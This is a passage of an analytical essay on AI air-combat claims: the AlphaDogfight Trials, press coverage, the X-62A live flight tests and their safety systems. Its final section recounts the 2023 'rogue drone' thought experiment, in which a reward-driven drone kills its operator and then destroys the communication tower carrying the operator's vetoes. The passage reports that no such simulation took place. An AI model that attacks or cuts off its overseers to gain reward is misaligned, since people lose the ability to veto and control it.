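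To fix the problem, the team trained the networks with inputs truncated to six decimal places and control commands truncated to two.

The finding shows how little a single simulated result can mean, but not that the agent was worse on the other chip. Almost anything can tip a close fight, and Pope and colleagues do not report that the agent won less often there overall. A real F-16's instruments and the flight model are both off by much more than a millionth. Judging how good such an agent is requires a win rate over many fights, preferably with realistic errors added.

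### From crashing to winning in nine months

The agents improved quickly. At the first trial, in November 2019 (October, according to DARPA), they had trouble just flying. Bell said Heron's agents were "not very good at flying" a week before that trial. By the second trial, in January 2020, the best agents were making moves that Javorsek's pilots recognized as basic fighter maneuvers.

The agents were still fragile. In an April video, Justin Mock, an F-16 pilot who later commentated on the final, said they coped well with predictable opponents but struggled with any that did something "even just a little different" (The Daily Beast, *Inside the Wild Finale of DARPA’s Simulated Drone Dogfights*). In the early trials, Heron's agents flew below the minimum altitude in almost half of their defensive situations. Heron made fixing this its priority for the last trial.

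The pandemic then delayed the final by four months, which probably affected who won. Darcey told Overt Defense that Heron had a large lead in April, but its rivals caught up while its agents had stopped improving, and it pulled ahead again only near the end. He wasn't sure Heron would have won in June or July.

### The scores

The final lasted three days. On the first day, the teams' agents fought programs that APL had written, which ranged from a target that flew straight and level to an agent trained entirely by fighting itself. On the second day, they fought each other. The best four advanced to a knockout on the third day, where each match had 20 fights and neither side started with an advantage.

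Heron beat Aurora Flight Sciences by 17 kills to 2, and Lockheed beat a small company called PhysicsAI by 13 to 2. In the final, Heron beat Lockheed by 16 to 4. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Heron's agent scored 213 kills against other programs and suffered 16.

The 16–4 score makes the final look more one-sided than it was. In most fights PHANG-MAN, Lockheed's agent, did not survive the first nose-to-nose exchange, but Falco usually came out of it with only a little health left. PHANG-MAN got its opponent in the cone 7% more often, but from farther away, where each moment did less damage. It also tended to stop attacking inside 800 ft, while Falco kept coming. By the damage formula, an aircraft that turns away at 800 ft gives up about 23% of the damage a perfect head-on pass can do. That was probably enough to turn a narrow difference in each fight into a lopsided score.

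When PHANG-MAN survived the first exchange, it could generally gain the better position and keep it. C4ISRNET reported that Mock noticed Heron's agent often made a textbook mistake, turning toward its opponent's expected position, and then recovered because of its "superior aiming ability". Lockheed's agent may well have been the better dogfighter in the traditional sense and Heron's the better shot, and under these rules the better shot won.

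Falco then met Banger, a District of Columbia Air National Guard pilot who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's selective Weapons Instructor Course. The five fights started from neutral positions at various altitudes. Falco won the first four quickly, as the aircraft met. In the fifth, Banger turned hard out of Falco's plane of motion and took the fight down toward the floor, where Heron's earlier agents had often crashed. He lasted longer but still lost. The match took about ten minutes.

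Pope and colleagues report that PHANG-MAN also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0, though far fewer people heard about this result. They don't name the pilot, who may have been Banger again.

### What five wins can establish

Five wins out of five sounds conclusive, but an agent doesn't need to be dominant to get them. As with Lee's losses to ALPHA, the length of the streak sets a limit. At the one-sided 95% level, the lowest win rate compatible with five straight wins is

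$$p = 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.55$$

An agent that beat Banger only 55% of the time would still have a one-in-twenty chance of winning all five fights. Falco would have needed 29 straight wins to raise the lower limit on its win rate from 55% to 90%.

The calculation assumes that the fights were independent, and they probably weren't. Banger flew all five in one session, against one agent, and lost the first four in much the same way. If a single cause, such as unfamiliarity with head-on attacks, decided all five, they provide less evidence than five independent fights would. If they provide only as much evidence as two independent fights, the lower limit drops to 22%.

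On balance, Falco was very probably much better than Banger at this particular game. The Navy commander counted 15 valid uses of the gun by the agent and none by the pilot, a much more lopsided result than an agent with a 55% win rate would normally produce. The rules also froze the agents during events, so only Banger could learn during the match. He had watched Falco's earlier fights and changed his tactics, but he never got a shot.

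Five fights with one person can't show how much pilots differ, so it is less clear how the AI would have done against others. Banger himself presumably won some fights in an earlier demonstration at APL. James Stavridis, a retired admiral who watched it, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Is the Next Top Gun* that Banger lost "more often than not" over about half a dozen runs. The agents had improved since then. Stavridis also thought the AI was learning throughout that demonstration, which is doubtful because the agents couldn't learn during the trial events.

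Lockheed's agent, PHANG-MAN, had a different design from Falco and lost heavily to it, but it also beat a trained fighter pilot 5–0. In Lockheed's own tests, PHANG-MAN won only 62 to 65 of 100 fights against each of three sparring partners, though some of those fights began with it at a disadvantage and so were harder than the match with the pilot. Its win over the pilot makes it less likely that Falco was simply lucky, and suggests that much of the advantage came from something both agents had. The obvious candidates are exact information, machine-precise aim, and scoring rules that rewarded the two together.

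A useful follow-up would have let several pilots practice head-on attacks in the simulator for a few weeks and then fly a long series of matches against the agents. DARPA did plan to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base so other pilots could try to beat the agents, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation*.

### Objections and replies

Critics complained most about Falco's perfect information. It always knew exactly where the enemy was, which no pilot in combat does. Asked whether any misconceptions needed correcting, Darcey himself raised the complaint that the agent had a great advantage and that the result was oversold. He answered, "absolutely it was", and added that the point had been to show that the technology deserved to be taken seriously.

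APL could partly answer this criticism because it had designed the pilot's display, with help from current and former pilots, to give him the same information as the agent. Banger's headset showed his opponent's range, closing speed and relative altitude. An icon pointed toward the other aircraft when it was out of view, and the display flashed red when he was being hit. This is more information than a pilot gets in a real F-16. But Banger had to read gauges and interpret a picture, while Falco received exact numbers it could use directly, so Falco gained more from the extra information. Even a perfectly fair contest would have been unrealistic, because both sides had information that neither would have in the air.

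Air Force training rules bar pilots from passing within 500 ft of each other in practice fights and limit the angles from which they may shoot. According to Javorsek, both aircraft routinely broke these limits in the simulator. Banger explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* that a pilot's habits come from those rules and that the AI exploited them.

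A good reply is that an enemy won't follow American training rules. Banger partly agreed. He told Aviation Week that in a real war he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that head-on shot. The Navy commander was impressed too, but he considered it a low-probability shot for a human, who would have about three seconds to aim, fire and avoid a collision. So the ban reflects a real danger as well as peacetime caution. That danger matters a great deal for Banger's F-16 and less for an uncrewed aircraft that its owner is willing to lose, but the simulator made no distinction between them.

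Banger flew from a chair with replica controls and a virtual-reality headset. Kaitlyn Lewis, writing for GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute whose team came sixth, pointed out in *Lessons Learned from 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials* (2020) that fighter pilots don't usually train in virtual reality, so the outcome might have been different in their own surroundings. They also lose the sensations of flight. But Banger was spared the physical strain. The last fight included a long turn at 9 g, nine times the force of gravity. The Navy commander once held 9 g for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge and then went home for a nap. A real jet would have been more familiar to Banger but also much more tiring, and it's hard to say which would have mattered more.

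Some critics objected that close-range gunfights hardly happen anymore. CSBA's *The Future of Air Warfare*, a commentary from a defense think tank, called them increasingly a relic and observed that perfect data made the trials a contest of reaction time. DARPA had never claimed otherwise. Its announcement of the trials quoted Javorsek as wanting "foundational AI elements for dogfights" for the program to build on (DARPA, 2019). Tim Grayson, who headed the DARPA office responsible, called dogfighting "a closed-world problem that an AI algorithm can learn really well", and air forces still teach it first for similar reasons.

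This justifies the choice of test, but it doesn't show that success will carry over to harder problems. Grayson's reason for choosing dogfights is also a reason to doubt that it will, because an open-ended problem with hidden enemies and uncertain sensors lacks the features that made dogfighting easy to learn.

The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) reported Javorsek's own worry that the winning agents might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered. "Modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed," he said. JSBSim has a good reputation for accuracy, and Falco stayed within the F-16's acceleration limits, but only flights in a real aircraft could settle the question. DARPA planned to move from the simulator to small drones and then to full-size jets, and the defense secretary soon promised live trials by 2024.

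### What DARPA said

DARPA officials varied in how cautiously they described the technology. David Honey, the agency's acting deputy director, opened the competition by saying the tools were "now ready for weapons systems designers", before Falco had fought Banger. Javorsek asked the Center for Public Integrity how today's fighter pilots were different from horse-mounted cavalry. After the match, he spoke of caveats and disclaimers, and estimated that even a perfect system would take about ten years to reach a combat jet such as the F-16.

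In DARPA's official statement, *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Javorsek calls the trials "a phenomenal success" but says that the AI consistently beat a human pilot "in this limited environment". The trials did succeed by DARPA's own standard, since the agency had said beforehand that the contest was about increasing trust in AI, whoever won. A live show with a striking result is a good way to increase trust, but it is less useful for finding out how much trust an agent deserves.

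In 2019, DARPA said that no existing AI could beat "a human strapped into a fighter jet" in a fast dogfight with hard turns. The Daily Beast quoted this as an example of outdated skepticism. Read literally, the statement was still true after the match, because Banger was not in a jet and felt no g-forces.

Mock's commentary could be quoted in both enthusiastic and cautious stories. He called the result "a giant leap" and Falco's aim "superhuman". He also gave the most accurate short summary of the day: "in this limited area, in this specific scenario, we've got AI that works."

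Both technical papers make broad claims that their own details qualify. DeMay and colleagues write in their abstract that AI agents "could surpass the performance of human experts", and add in their conclusion that the agents won with "some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information". Pope and colleagues write that their agent "outperformed human expert pilots", in the plural, though the only score they give against a person is from one match, which the agent won 5–0.

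### What the press kept

Nearly every outlet made it clear somewhere that the fights were simulated, which is an improvement on the coverage of ALPHA. But the reports didn't explain how the simulation differed from combat.

The specialist press covered the trials best, with some slips. Aviation Week gave the fullest list of caveats, in the same article that referred to "billions of dogfights". C4ISRNET said plainly that the conditions weren't realistic. Aviation Today (2020) reported the AI's perfect information, but described Banger, a recent graduate, as one of the Air Force's "most experienced F-16 weapons instructors", and the trials as a contest with Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps pilots. Breaking Defense used "Slays" in the headline of a sober article about a "simple, one-on-one combat scenario". Trevithick (2020), in *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight*,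 doubted whether live flights would go the same way.

Air & Space Forces Magazine explained the training rules well, but its report on the match listed the AI's ability to adjust "on a 'nanosecond level'" as one of its advantages. Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second, a hundred million times slower. Aitken (2020), in *AI pilot beats human in clean sweep of virtual F-16 dogfights*, repeated the error for Fox News two days after the magazine's report.

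Among general outlets, Fortune was the most careful. Pressman (2020), in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here’s who won*, described the weapon as "essentially a laser beam" and wrote that the result didn't mean the program could have beaten a human in real combat. The least careful was The National Interest. Its article *How an F-16 Fighter Jet Lost a Dog Fight to a Computer* (2020) opened with a drone that had "defeated a manned F-16", although the contest involved no actual drone or F-16. The article did call the exercise a simulation, and later explained why that mattered.

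The boldest claims came from a commentator. OODA Loop's *AI Wins Against Humans In Simulated Air To Air Combat* (2020) suggested that 2020 might be remembered as the year when AI "was proven to be better than humans" at air combat. It said the simulations were built "to exactly mimic the characteristics of real flight" and argued that the White House and Congress might have to force the Air Force to change course. The article made these claims under a headline that includes the word "simulated", so the word alone does not guarantee cautious reporting.

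Three facts would have helped readers most: that the agent had perfect information, that a cone replaced the gun, and that pilots may not practice the attack that beat Banger. These outlets reported them as follows:

| | Perfect information | Cone or beam instead of a gun | Limits on head-on attacks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Week | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aviation Today | Yes | Only in a quotation | No |
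| C4ISRNET | Yes | No | Briefly |
| The Next Web | Yes | No | No |
| Air & Space Forces Magazine | No | No | Yes |
| Center for Public Integrity | No | No | Yes |
| Pressman | No | Yes | No |
| Breaking Defense | No | No | No |
| Aitken | No | No | No |
| The National Interest | No | No | No |
| OODA Loop | No | No | No |

Reporters missed the caveat about the cone most often, perhaps because DARPA and its commentators kept talking about guns and shots. It may also be the most important of the three caveats, since the cone shaped the tactic that won the tournament.

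Later commentary was calmer. Tucker Hamilton, an Air Force test pilot, told The Cipher Brief that the match was significant but "must be understood in the context of the demonstration". Hunt complained in *Welcome to the future of air combat*, published in the Royal Aeronautical Society's magazine, that general commentators had confused "test" with "prove". He listed what the scenario left out, including missiles, radar, wingmen and fuel concerns, and judged that an agent that considered only the next five to ten seconds would almost surely lose a real fight.

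The short version of the story was still repeated after these corrections. In 2024, after agents had flown a real jet against a crewed F-16, The European's *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight* reported that AI agents had earlier "defeated human pilots in all five virtual match ups", although Banger was the only human pilot in those five.

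## The X-62A, 2022 to 2024: what changed when agents flew a real jet

The AlphaDogfight Trials left open whether the winning agents had learned to fly an F-16 or only to exploit a simulation of one. The US Air Force began to test this in December 2022, when AI agents flew a real fighter, the X-62A, over the Mojave Desert. By September 2023 the jet was flying mock dogfights against a crewed F-16.

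The X-62A flights showed that agents trained in simulation could maneuver a full-size jet near another without an accident. The Air Force has never said who won the 2023 dogfights, but news outlets reported that AI was already beating human pilots.

### A jet that imitates other jets

The X-62A, also called VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft), is a two-seat F-16 that has been flying since the 1990s. Engineers can program it to respond to its controls like a cargo plane, a business jet or an unbuilt design, so that test pilots can feel how that aircraft would handle.

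Chris Cotting, research director at the Air Force Test Pilot School, which owns the jet, described how it was prepared for AI in Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI* (2023). About $15 million of upgrades gave the X-62A new computers and a new simulation system. Lockheed Martin supplied software that lets an agent from any company fly it. On a typical test, the pilot brings the jet to the right altitude and speed and turns on the simulation system. The person in the front seat then picks an agent on a tablet and presses a button to give it control.

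Even when the school wants to test an F-16, it has the X-62A imitate one, so the agent flies a simulated F-16 that runs on a real one. Cotting said this removes the quirks of the individual jet. Lockheed's Que Harris explained in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* that agents send commands "as if they were sending commands into the simulated model".

When an agent commands a roll, the X-62A's software calculates how a simulated aircraft would roll and moves the jet's control surfaces to match. This is sensible engineering, but it also narrows the gap between simulator and flight. If the simulated aircraft resembles the one the agent trained on, this setup hides some errors in flight dynamics that a real flight could otherwise expose. The air, the engine and the control delays are still real, but an agent connected directly to an ordinary F-16 would probably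 face a larger gap.

### What the safety system makes possible

A safety pilot always sits in the back seat and can switch the agent off at any moment. The job requires an experienced F-16 instructor with special training, and by early 2023 only three people had qualified.

The jet also has an automatic system from the late 1990s, which the school left unchanged for the AI work. According to The Air Current, the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft gets close to one, a "safety trip" disconnects the agent, steadies the jet and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, found this "disconcerting" because for a moment things still seem to be going wrong.

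Without this protection, getting the agents into the air would have been very difficult. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the school, said that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine-learning agents for systems that keep an aircraft flying. The protection let the school rate every test "low risk", which according to Gray means no riskier than normal F-16 flying, even though the pilots were "completely unproven robots". Engineers could also change an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours, because the safety system works the same way whatever the agent does.

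A safe flight in the X-62A is better evidence about the jet's safety system than about the agent, because the system could prevent a crash that the agent would have caused in an ordinary jet.

The rules also limited how low and how close agents could fight. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* (2025), a case study by one of the companies that supplied agents, gives two of the conditions that ended an engagement: descending below 10,000 ft, or coming within 1,000 ft of another aircraft. In AlphaDogfight, the minimum altitude was 1,000 ft, and agents sometimes came within 100 ft of a collision.

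### December 2022: a real jet and virtual enemies

An AI agent first flew the X-62A on December 9, and a second agent from a different program flew it less than two hours later. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 flight tests between December 1 and 16, but Terry Wilson, who ran the laboratory's share of the work, gave Breaking Defense approximate figures that add up to 14.

Two programs shared the jet. Agents from DARPA's ACE program fought within visual range against opponents controlled by other software. The laboratory's agents practiced basic flying and navigation, then fought a simulated enemy beyond visual range. The programs tested both kinds of air combat on a real aircraft in the same month, but the later publicity was almost entirely about dogfights.

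DARPA's agents came from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL, the laboratory that had built the AlphaDogfight simulator. Shield AI had bought Heron Systems, the maker of Falco, in 2021. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the X-62A let the program skip the planned tests on small aircraft and save a year or more.

The enemies and weapons were simulated, so these flights tested whether an agent could control a real jet in simulated combat. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he did not describe.

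One 2024 article reported the total flight time from these tests as a single continuous flight. Lockheed Martin had announced that an AI agent flew the jet for more than 17 hours during the tests, according to Mönch's *First Engagement of AI on a Tactical Aircraft*. That averages about 85 minutes for each of the 12 flights. Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* described tests "over a 17-hr. period". The Washington Examiner's *Air Force making gains in artificial intelligence with AI-piloted F-16 flight* (2024) said the X-62A had flown "for 17 hours straight" and broken a record. The same article gave the speed of the jet's later mock dogfight as "over 55 miles per hour", presumably a slip for 550.

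### Rewriting the software between flights

The X-62A made 21 test flights for ACE between December 2022 and September 2023, according to The War Zone. Over that period the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software and reprogrammed the agents almost daily.

Officials have often quoted the figure, which shows how fast the team could work. It also means that no version of an agent flew very much. The software that flew in September was very different from the software of the previous December, so the 21 flights did not all test the same agent. To measure a win rate for any one agent, the engineers would have had to stop changing it for a while.

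The total also presumably includes both corrections to behavior that had looked fine in simulation and changes that added features or prepared for the next test. Only the corrections would be evidence of the simulation gap, and the Air Force has not said how many there were.

### September 2023: a crewed opponent

For about two weeks in September 2023, the X-62A flew against F-16s flown by human pilots. The agents began with defensive maneuvers, moved on to attacking, and finished with nose-to-nose passes. The official announcement, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reported that the aircraft came as close as 2,000 ft "at 1,200 miles per hour".

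The 1,200 mph figure was almost certainly the combined speed of two jets approaching each other at about 600 mph each. Valpiani spoke of 1,200 mph "of closure" in The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies Up Close*. The Washington Times (2024) reported it as the X-62A's own speed, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reported that the jet flew at Mach 2.

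Even at the correct speed, two aircraft 2,000 ft apart and flying straight at each other are 1.1 seconds from a collision. A safety pilot has almost no time to notice and correct a mistake, so letting an agent fly such a pass required confidence in the agent and the system around it.

The distance would have made a great difference to Falco, though. AlphaDogfight's imaginary gun reached from 3,000 ft down to 500 ft and did most of its damage at the near end. If a head-on pass stops at 2,000 ft, the share of the full damage that it can do under that formula is

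$$\frac{\int_{2000}^{3000}(3000-d)\,\mathrm{d}d}{\int_{500}^{3000}(3000-d)\,\mathrm{d}d} = 0.16$$

So an agent would do 84% less damage, or 36% less if it continued to Shield AI's limit of 1,000 ft. A safety distance alone could therefore remove most of the value of the tactic that beat Banger. These figures don't show who won in 2023, because the Air Force has not published how it scored simulated shots that year.

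The agents also tracked the opposing jet using data that it sent them. At a press briefing in April 2024, Hefron said in response to a question from Brian Everstine of Aviation Week that both jets carried pods that exchanged their position and other flight data, which the X-62A passed to the agent. He added that this data was noisier than in a simulator. An enemy would not provide it, and the X-62A had no sensors of its own that could have replaced it in every direction. The written announcements from DARPA and the Air Force two days before the briefing had not mentioned the link.

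Valpiani defended the arrangement as a way to study one thing at a time. That is good test practice, because if the agent had lost sight of its opponent and flown badly, engineers would have had trouble telling a sensing problem from a flying problem. But the arrangement leaves out one of the hardest parts of a dogfight, keeping track of the opponent. Radar in the nose covers only a cone ahead, and ordinary cameras do not directly measure distance.

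In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, from August 2026, a spokesman for the base compared new tests with the simulated dogfights of 2024, in which he said human operators locked onto the targets while the AI flew the plane. It isn't clear whether the same was true in 2023.

Pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights, and a speaker in DARPA's video said there were no violations of the training rules. This was a large change in behavior from the 2020 simulator, where agents had routinely broken the 500 ft separation rule. But the statement about the switch covers only what the pilots did, and the Air Force has not published how often the automatic system disconnected an agent. That figure would better measure how close the agents came to trouble.

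### How flight differed from simulation

Public descriptions of how the flights differed from simulation are mostly short and vague. DARPA mentioned "some differences". After the 2023 dogfights, Valpiani spoke of "many deviations, many differences from the simulation environments", even with the opponent's position supplied to the agents, but he gave no figures.

Gray made a stronger case for flying, but he undersold the simulators when he told the Associated Press that until you actually fly, "it's all guesswork". The Los Angeles Times ran the AP story as *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force's leader for a historic ride* (2024). Agents that had learned to fly in simulators controlled a real jet for many hours in December 2022 without a major problem, which would be very unlikely if the simulations were only guesswork.

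According to Shield AI, pilots on early test flights complained that its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. An attacker who arrives too fast has little time to aim and may overshoot or collide with the target. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance. Engineers added it to the agent's training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

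Shield AI presents this as a case of simulation and flight not matching "one-to-one", but the agent may have been closing just as fast in the simulator, where the scoring allowed it and nobody was aboard to feel uncomfortable. If so, the behavior transferred unchanged, and the fault was in what the training rewarded. A more accurate model of the F-16 would not have helped, though having a pilot watch the simulated fights might have. Checking this would require the agent's closing speeds in both settings, which Shield AI doesn't give.

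Before an agent flew, the company also expected it to score kills in more than 90% of the fights it began on the offensive and to die in fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive. If the overeager agent had met that standard, as it presumably had, a high kill rate did not guarantee that pilots would find an agent's attacks usable.

ACE's agents had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation, but Hefron also told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the simulations had no rules for how "not to break the airplane". The team added such rules before the live dogfights. Falco had stayed within the F-16's acceleration limits in 2020, but an airframe has other limits too, and Hefron did not say which ones were missing. The agents that won in simulation had more freedom than the agents that flew, so their wins are weak evidence of how the restricted versions would do, even against the same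 pilots.

### A safety filter, with a human flying

A different experiment on the same jet produced more exact data. The Test Pilot School tested software that stops a pilot from breaking set limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports five flights and 14 test points between September 9 and 20, 2024. A human flew the aircraft throughout, with instructions to push against the limits.

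The X-62A's safety trips are abrupt, because they disconnect whatever is flying. The new filter, called Guardrails, takes over gradually. It keeps calculating what would happen if the jet immediately began a level 180° turn, a maneuver chosen as a safe way out. From that it gets a number, $h$, for the smallest margin the jet would have left along the way. It then mixes the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

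$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

With plenty of margin, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the pilot notices nothing. When the margin is gone, $\lambda$ is 1 and the backup turn has full control. The constant $\beta$ sets how early the filter starts to interfere.

In one test, the filter had to keep the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 ft. The pilot tried to fly above the ceiling and then below the floor, but the jet stayed within both limits.

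The results for g-forces were slightly less tidy, and they offer a rare measured difference between a model and the X-62A. The limits were 0.2 and 4 g, and the pilot pulled hard on the stick to ask for much more. Singletary and colleagues had modeled the jet's response as a simple lag,

$$\dot{N}_z = \frac{u_z - N_z}{\tau_z}$$

where $N_z$ is the g-force, $u_z$ is the g-force that the filter commands, and $\tau_z$ sets how slowly the aircraft responds. In this model $N_z$ moves toward the command and never passes it. Capping the command at 4 g should therefore have been enough to keep the jet at or below 4 g.

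The real jet exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues link the overshoots to the delay between the command and the aircraft's response. The overshoots were harmless here, and a slightly lower cap would probably have prevented them, but they were impossible in the model. The paper nevertheless reports a 100% success rate and says the filter satisfied the prescribed constraints in every test, which is true only if overshoots of a fraction of a g are ignored.

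Singletary and colleagues say the filter can supervise AI agents as well as people, but these flights didn't test that. The claim is plausible because the calculation doesn't depend on who or what issues the command. However, a pilot who pushes against one limit at a time may be easier to keep within bounds than an agent that has learned to fly near several limits at once.

### The missing score

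Officials declined to give the results of the September 2023 dogfights, citing national security. Hefron gave a second reason in Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, saying that asking who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance of the testing".

He has a point, because some of the fights began with one aircraft already at a disadvantage, and a bare count of wins could mislead. Publishing the starting positions along with the count would solve this. In 2020, however, DARPA was willing to report the 5–0 score on its own.

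Because the results are secret, outsiders can't use the flights to check the simulator wins. The public accounts also omit the number of engagements, the experience of the opposing pilots, the rules for simulated shots, and any table comparing an agent's performance in the simulator with its performance in the jet. The secrecy isn't evidence that the agents lost, since the Air Force would have just as much reason to hide a very good result from China as a bad one.

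In December 2023 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said that DARPA had just briefed him on combat between crewed and uncrewed fighters. "The AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test," he said, as DefenseScoop later reported in *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*. He did not say whether the test took place in the air. It was probably in a simulator, since Hefron described consistent wins in simulation. Either way, Kendall's reference to how DARPA structured the test is an important qualification.

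Kendall attributed the advantage to speed. He said the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act, while the AI needs a microsecond. A computer may well finish a calculation that quickly, but controlling an aircraft is slower, and even Falco moved its controls only about ten times a second.

Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told The War Zone in April 2024 that the company's agent wins "99.9% of engagements", but he did not say against whom. It would take about 3,000 straight wins to be 95% confident that an agent's true win rate was at least 99.9%. Twenty-one flights, shared among several companies, could not have included nearly that many fights. Shield AI runs millions of simulated dogfights a day, so the figure almost certainly measures how the agent does against the opponents in the company's simulator.

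### The secretary's ride

On May 2, 2024, with the Associated Press and NBC present, Kendall flew in the front seat of the X-62A while agents flew it against a crewed F-16. The jet exceeded 550 mph, pulled 5 g and came within 1,000 ft of its opponent. *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, the Air Force's own account by Hatch and Kozaitis, describes a series of test points in which neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

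Kendall gave the clearest public hint of how agents performed against a human pilot in the air. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* (2024), he said he had started the automation in about 10 or a dozen situations, with three different agents, against a very good pilot with two or three thousand hours of experience. "It was roughly an even fight," he said. He thought the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot, but added that the technology was "not quite ready yet".

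A dozen situations can give only a rough estimate of the agents' win rate. If the agents had won six of twelve fights from equal starting positions, the 95% confidence interval for their true win rate would be 21% to 79%. For one of the three agents, with two wins out of four, it would be 7% to 93%. There was only one opposing pilot that day, and Kendall did not say how many of the situations had a clear winner.

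Kendall was promoting a plan for more than 1,000 uncrewed aircraft, and the Associated Press wrote that he had come partly to make a public statement of confidence in AI. These interests make his modest verdict more believable, because they gave him a strong reason to say so if the agents had dominated the fight.

*The Air Force's dogfighting AI is already roughly equal in skill to career pilots*, an article on Sandboxx, a news site for the military community, turned the remark into a general rating. It worked out how many years a pilot needs to log 3,000 hours, and on that basis ranked the AI with "some of the nation's most experienced and capable aviators". But it was the AI's opponent who had flown those hours. Fighting evenly against an experienced pilot, with a data link that reports the pilot's position, doesn't mean the agent has everything the pilot learned in those years.

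### "Already beating human pilots"

The Associated Press made the strongest claim about the flights in a single sentence of its story, reporting that some AI versions in testing on the X-62A "are already beating human pilots in air-to-air combat". It named no source for this and gave no score.

Other outlets repeated it within days. Nolan's *AI 'pilots' are getting so good they're sometimes beating humans in dogfights* cited the Associated Press as its source. The aviation magazine Flying wrote that the X-62A had advanced "to the point that it can actually defeat human pilots in air combat". The South China Morning Post ran the Associated Press text under the headline *US air force's AI-powered F-16 jet comes up trumps in dogfight*, as if Kendall's flight had ended with a winner.

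No public evidence shows that agents beat pilots in the air more often than they lost to them, and Kendall's description of an even fight, given less than a week after his flight, counts against it. The sentence could still be true in a weak sense, because if the fight in May was roughly even, the agents probably came out ahead in some situations. By Hefron's account, it is also true of simulated fights, and the reporter may have heard about those.

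"First AI dogfight" is a more accurate description. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) claimed only that AI had, for the first time, flown a real F-16 in close-range "combat scenarios" against another flown by a human pilot. The two jets did maneuver against each other at close range, which is what most people mean by a dogfight. Readers needed to know about the data link to understand how much of the fight the agent handled, but the first announcements didn't mention it.

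Gray said in the official announcement that dogfighting was a problem to solve so that the school could start testing AI in the air, and that seeing the X-62A as an aircraft that can dogfight "misses the point". His account fits the evidence better than any of the headlines. The best-supported results are that unproven agents flew a fighter safely inside a protective system, that engineers could change them within hours, and that the agents followed training rules that earlier agents had ignored.

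Gray also overreached by saying that every lesson from the flights applies to every task an autonomous system might be given. The safety trips and quick software changes should be useful for many kinds of aircraft. A rule about how fast to approach a target for a gunshot is much less useful to a drone that has to find its enemy by radar and fire from far away. According to Kendall, such long-range attacks are the main job of the uncrewed fighters the Air Force wants to buy.

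## The "rogue drone" of 2023: a thought experiment reported as a simulator test

A colonel described a thought experiment in which an AI-controlled US Air Force drone killed its own operator, but spoke as if the Air Force had run it. At the start of June 2023, news spread that this had happened in a simulation, although no such simulation had taken place.

Unlike the stories about ALPHA, Falco and the X-62A's agents, which were about what AI can do in air combat, the drone story was about what an AI would choose to do, since bombing your own side takes no unusual skill. It exaggerated the technology's danger, whereas reports of simulator wins had mostly exaggerated its promise.

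### What the colonel said

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on May 23–24, 2023. He is the test pilot who told The Cipher Brief that the AlphaDogfight match had to be understood in context.

Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) summarized his talk for the society in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?" They wrote that in "one simulated test" a drone had to destroy surface-to-air missile (SAM) sites, while a human made the final decision on each attack. In their account, the drone earned points for destroying sites. When the operator's refusals kept it from getting those points, it attacked the operator.

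They also quoted Hamilton: "We were training it in simulation to identify and target a SAM threat." In his account, the trainers then took points away from the drone for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

If the quotation is accurate, the mistake began with Hamilton, and the society's writers had good reason to think he meant a real test. But their account included no date, program, simulator or number of runs, any of which would have given other reporters something to check.

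### How far the correction traveled

Reports of the talk emerged on Thursday, June 1, according to OODA Loop. The next day, Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek said in a statement published by Navy Times (2023), "This was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation." She also suggested that Hamilton's comments had been taken out of context, which is hard to reconcile with the quotation.

Hamilton was more direct in a notice that the society added to its article on June 2, reproduced in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. He admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the thought experiment came from "outside the military". "We've never run that experiment," he added. The Air Force had an obvious interest in denying the story, but the denial is more convincing than the original account, which gave no details of a test.

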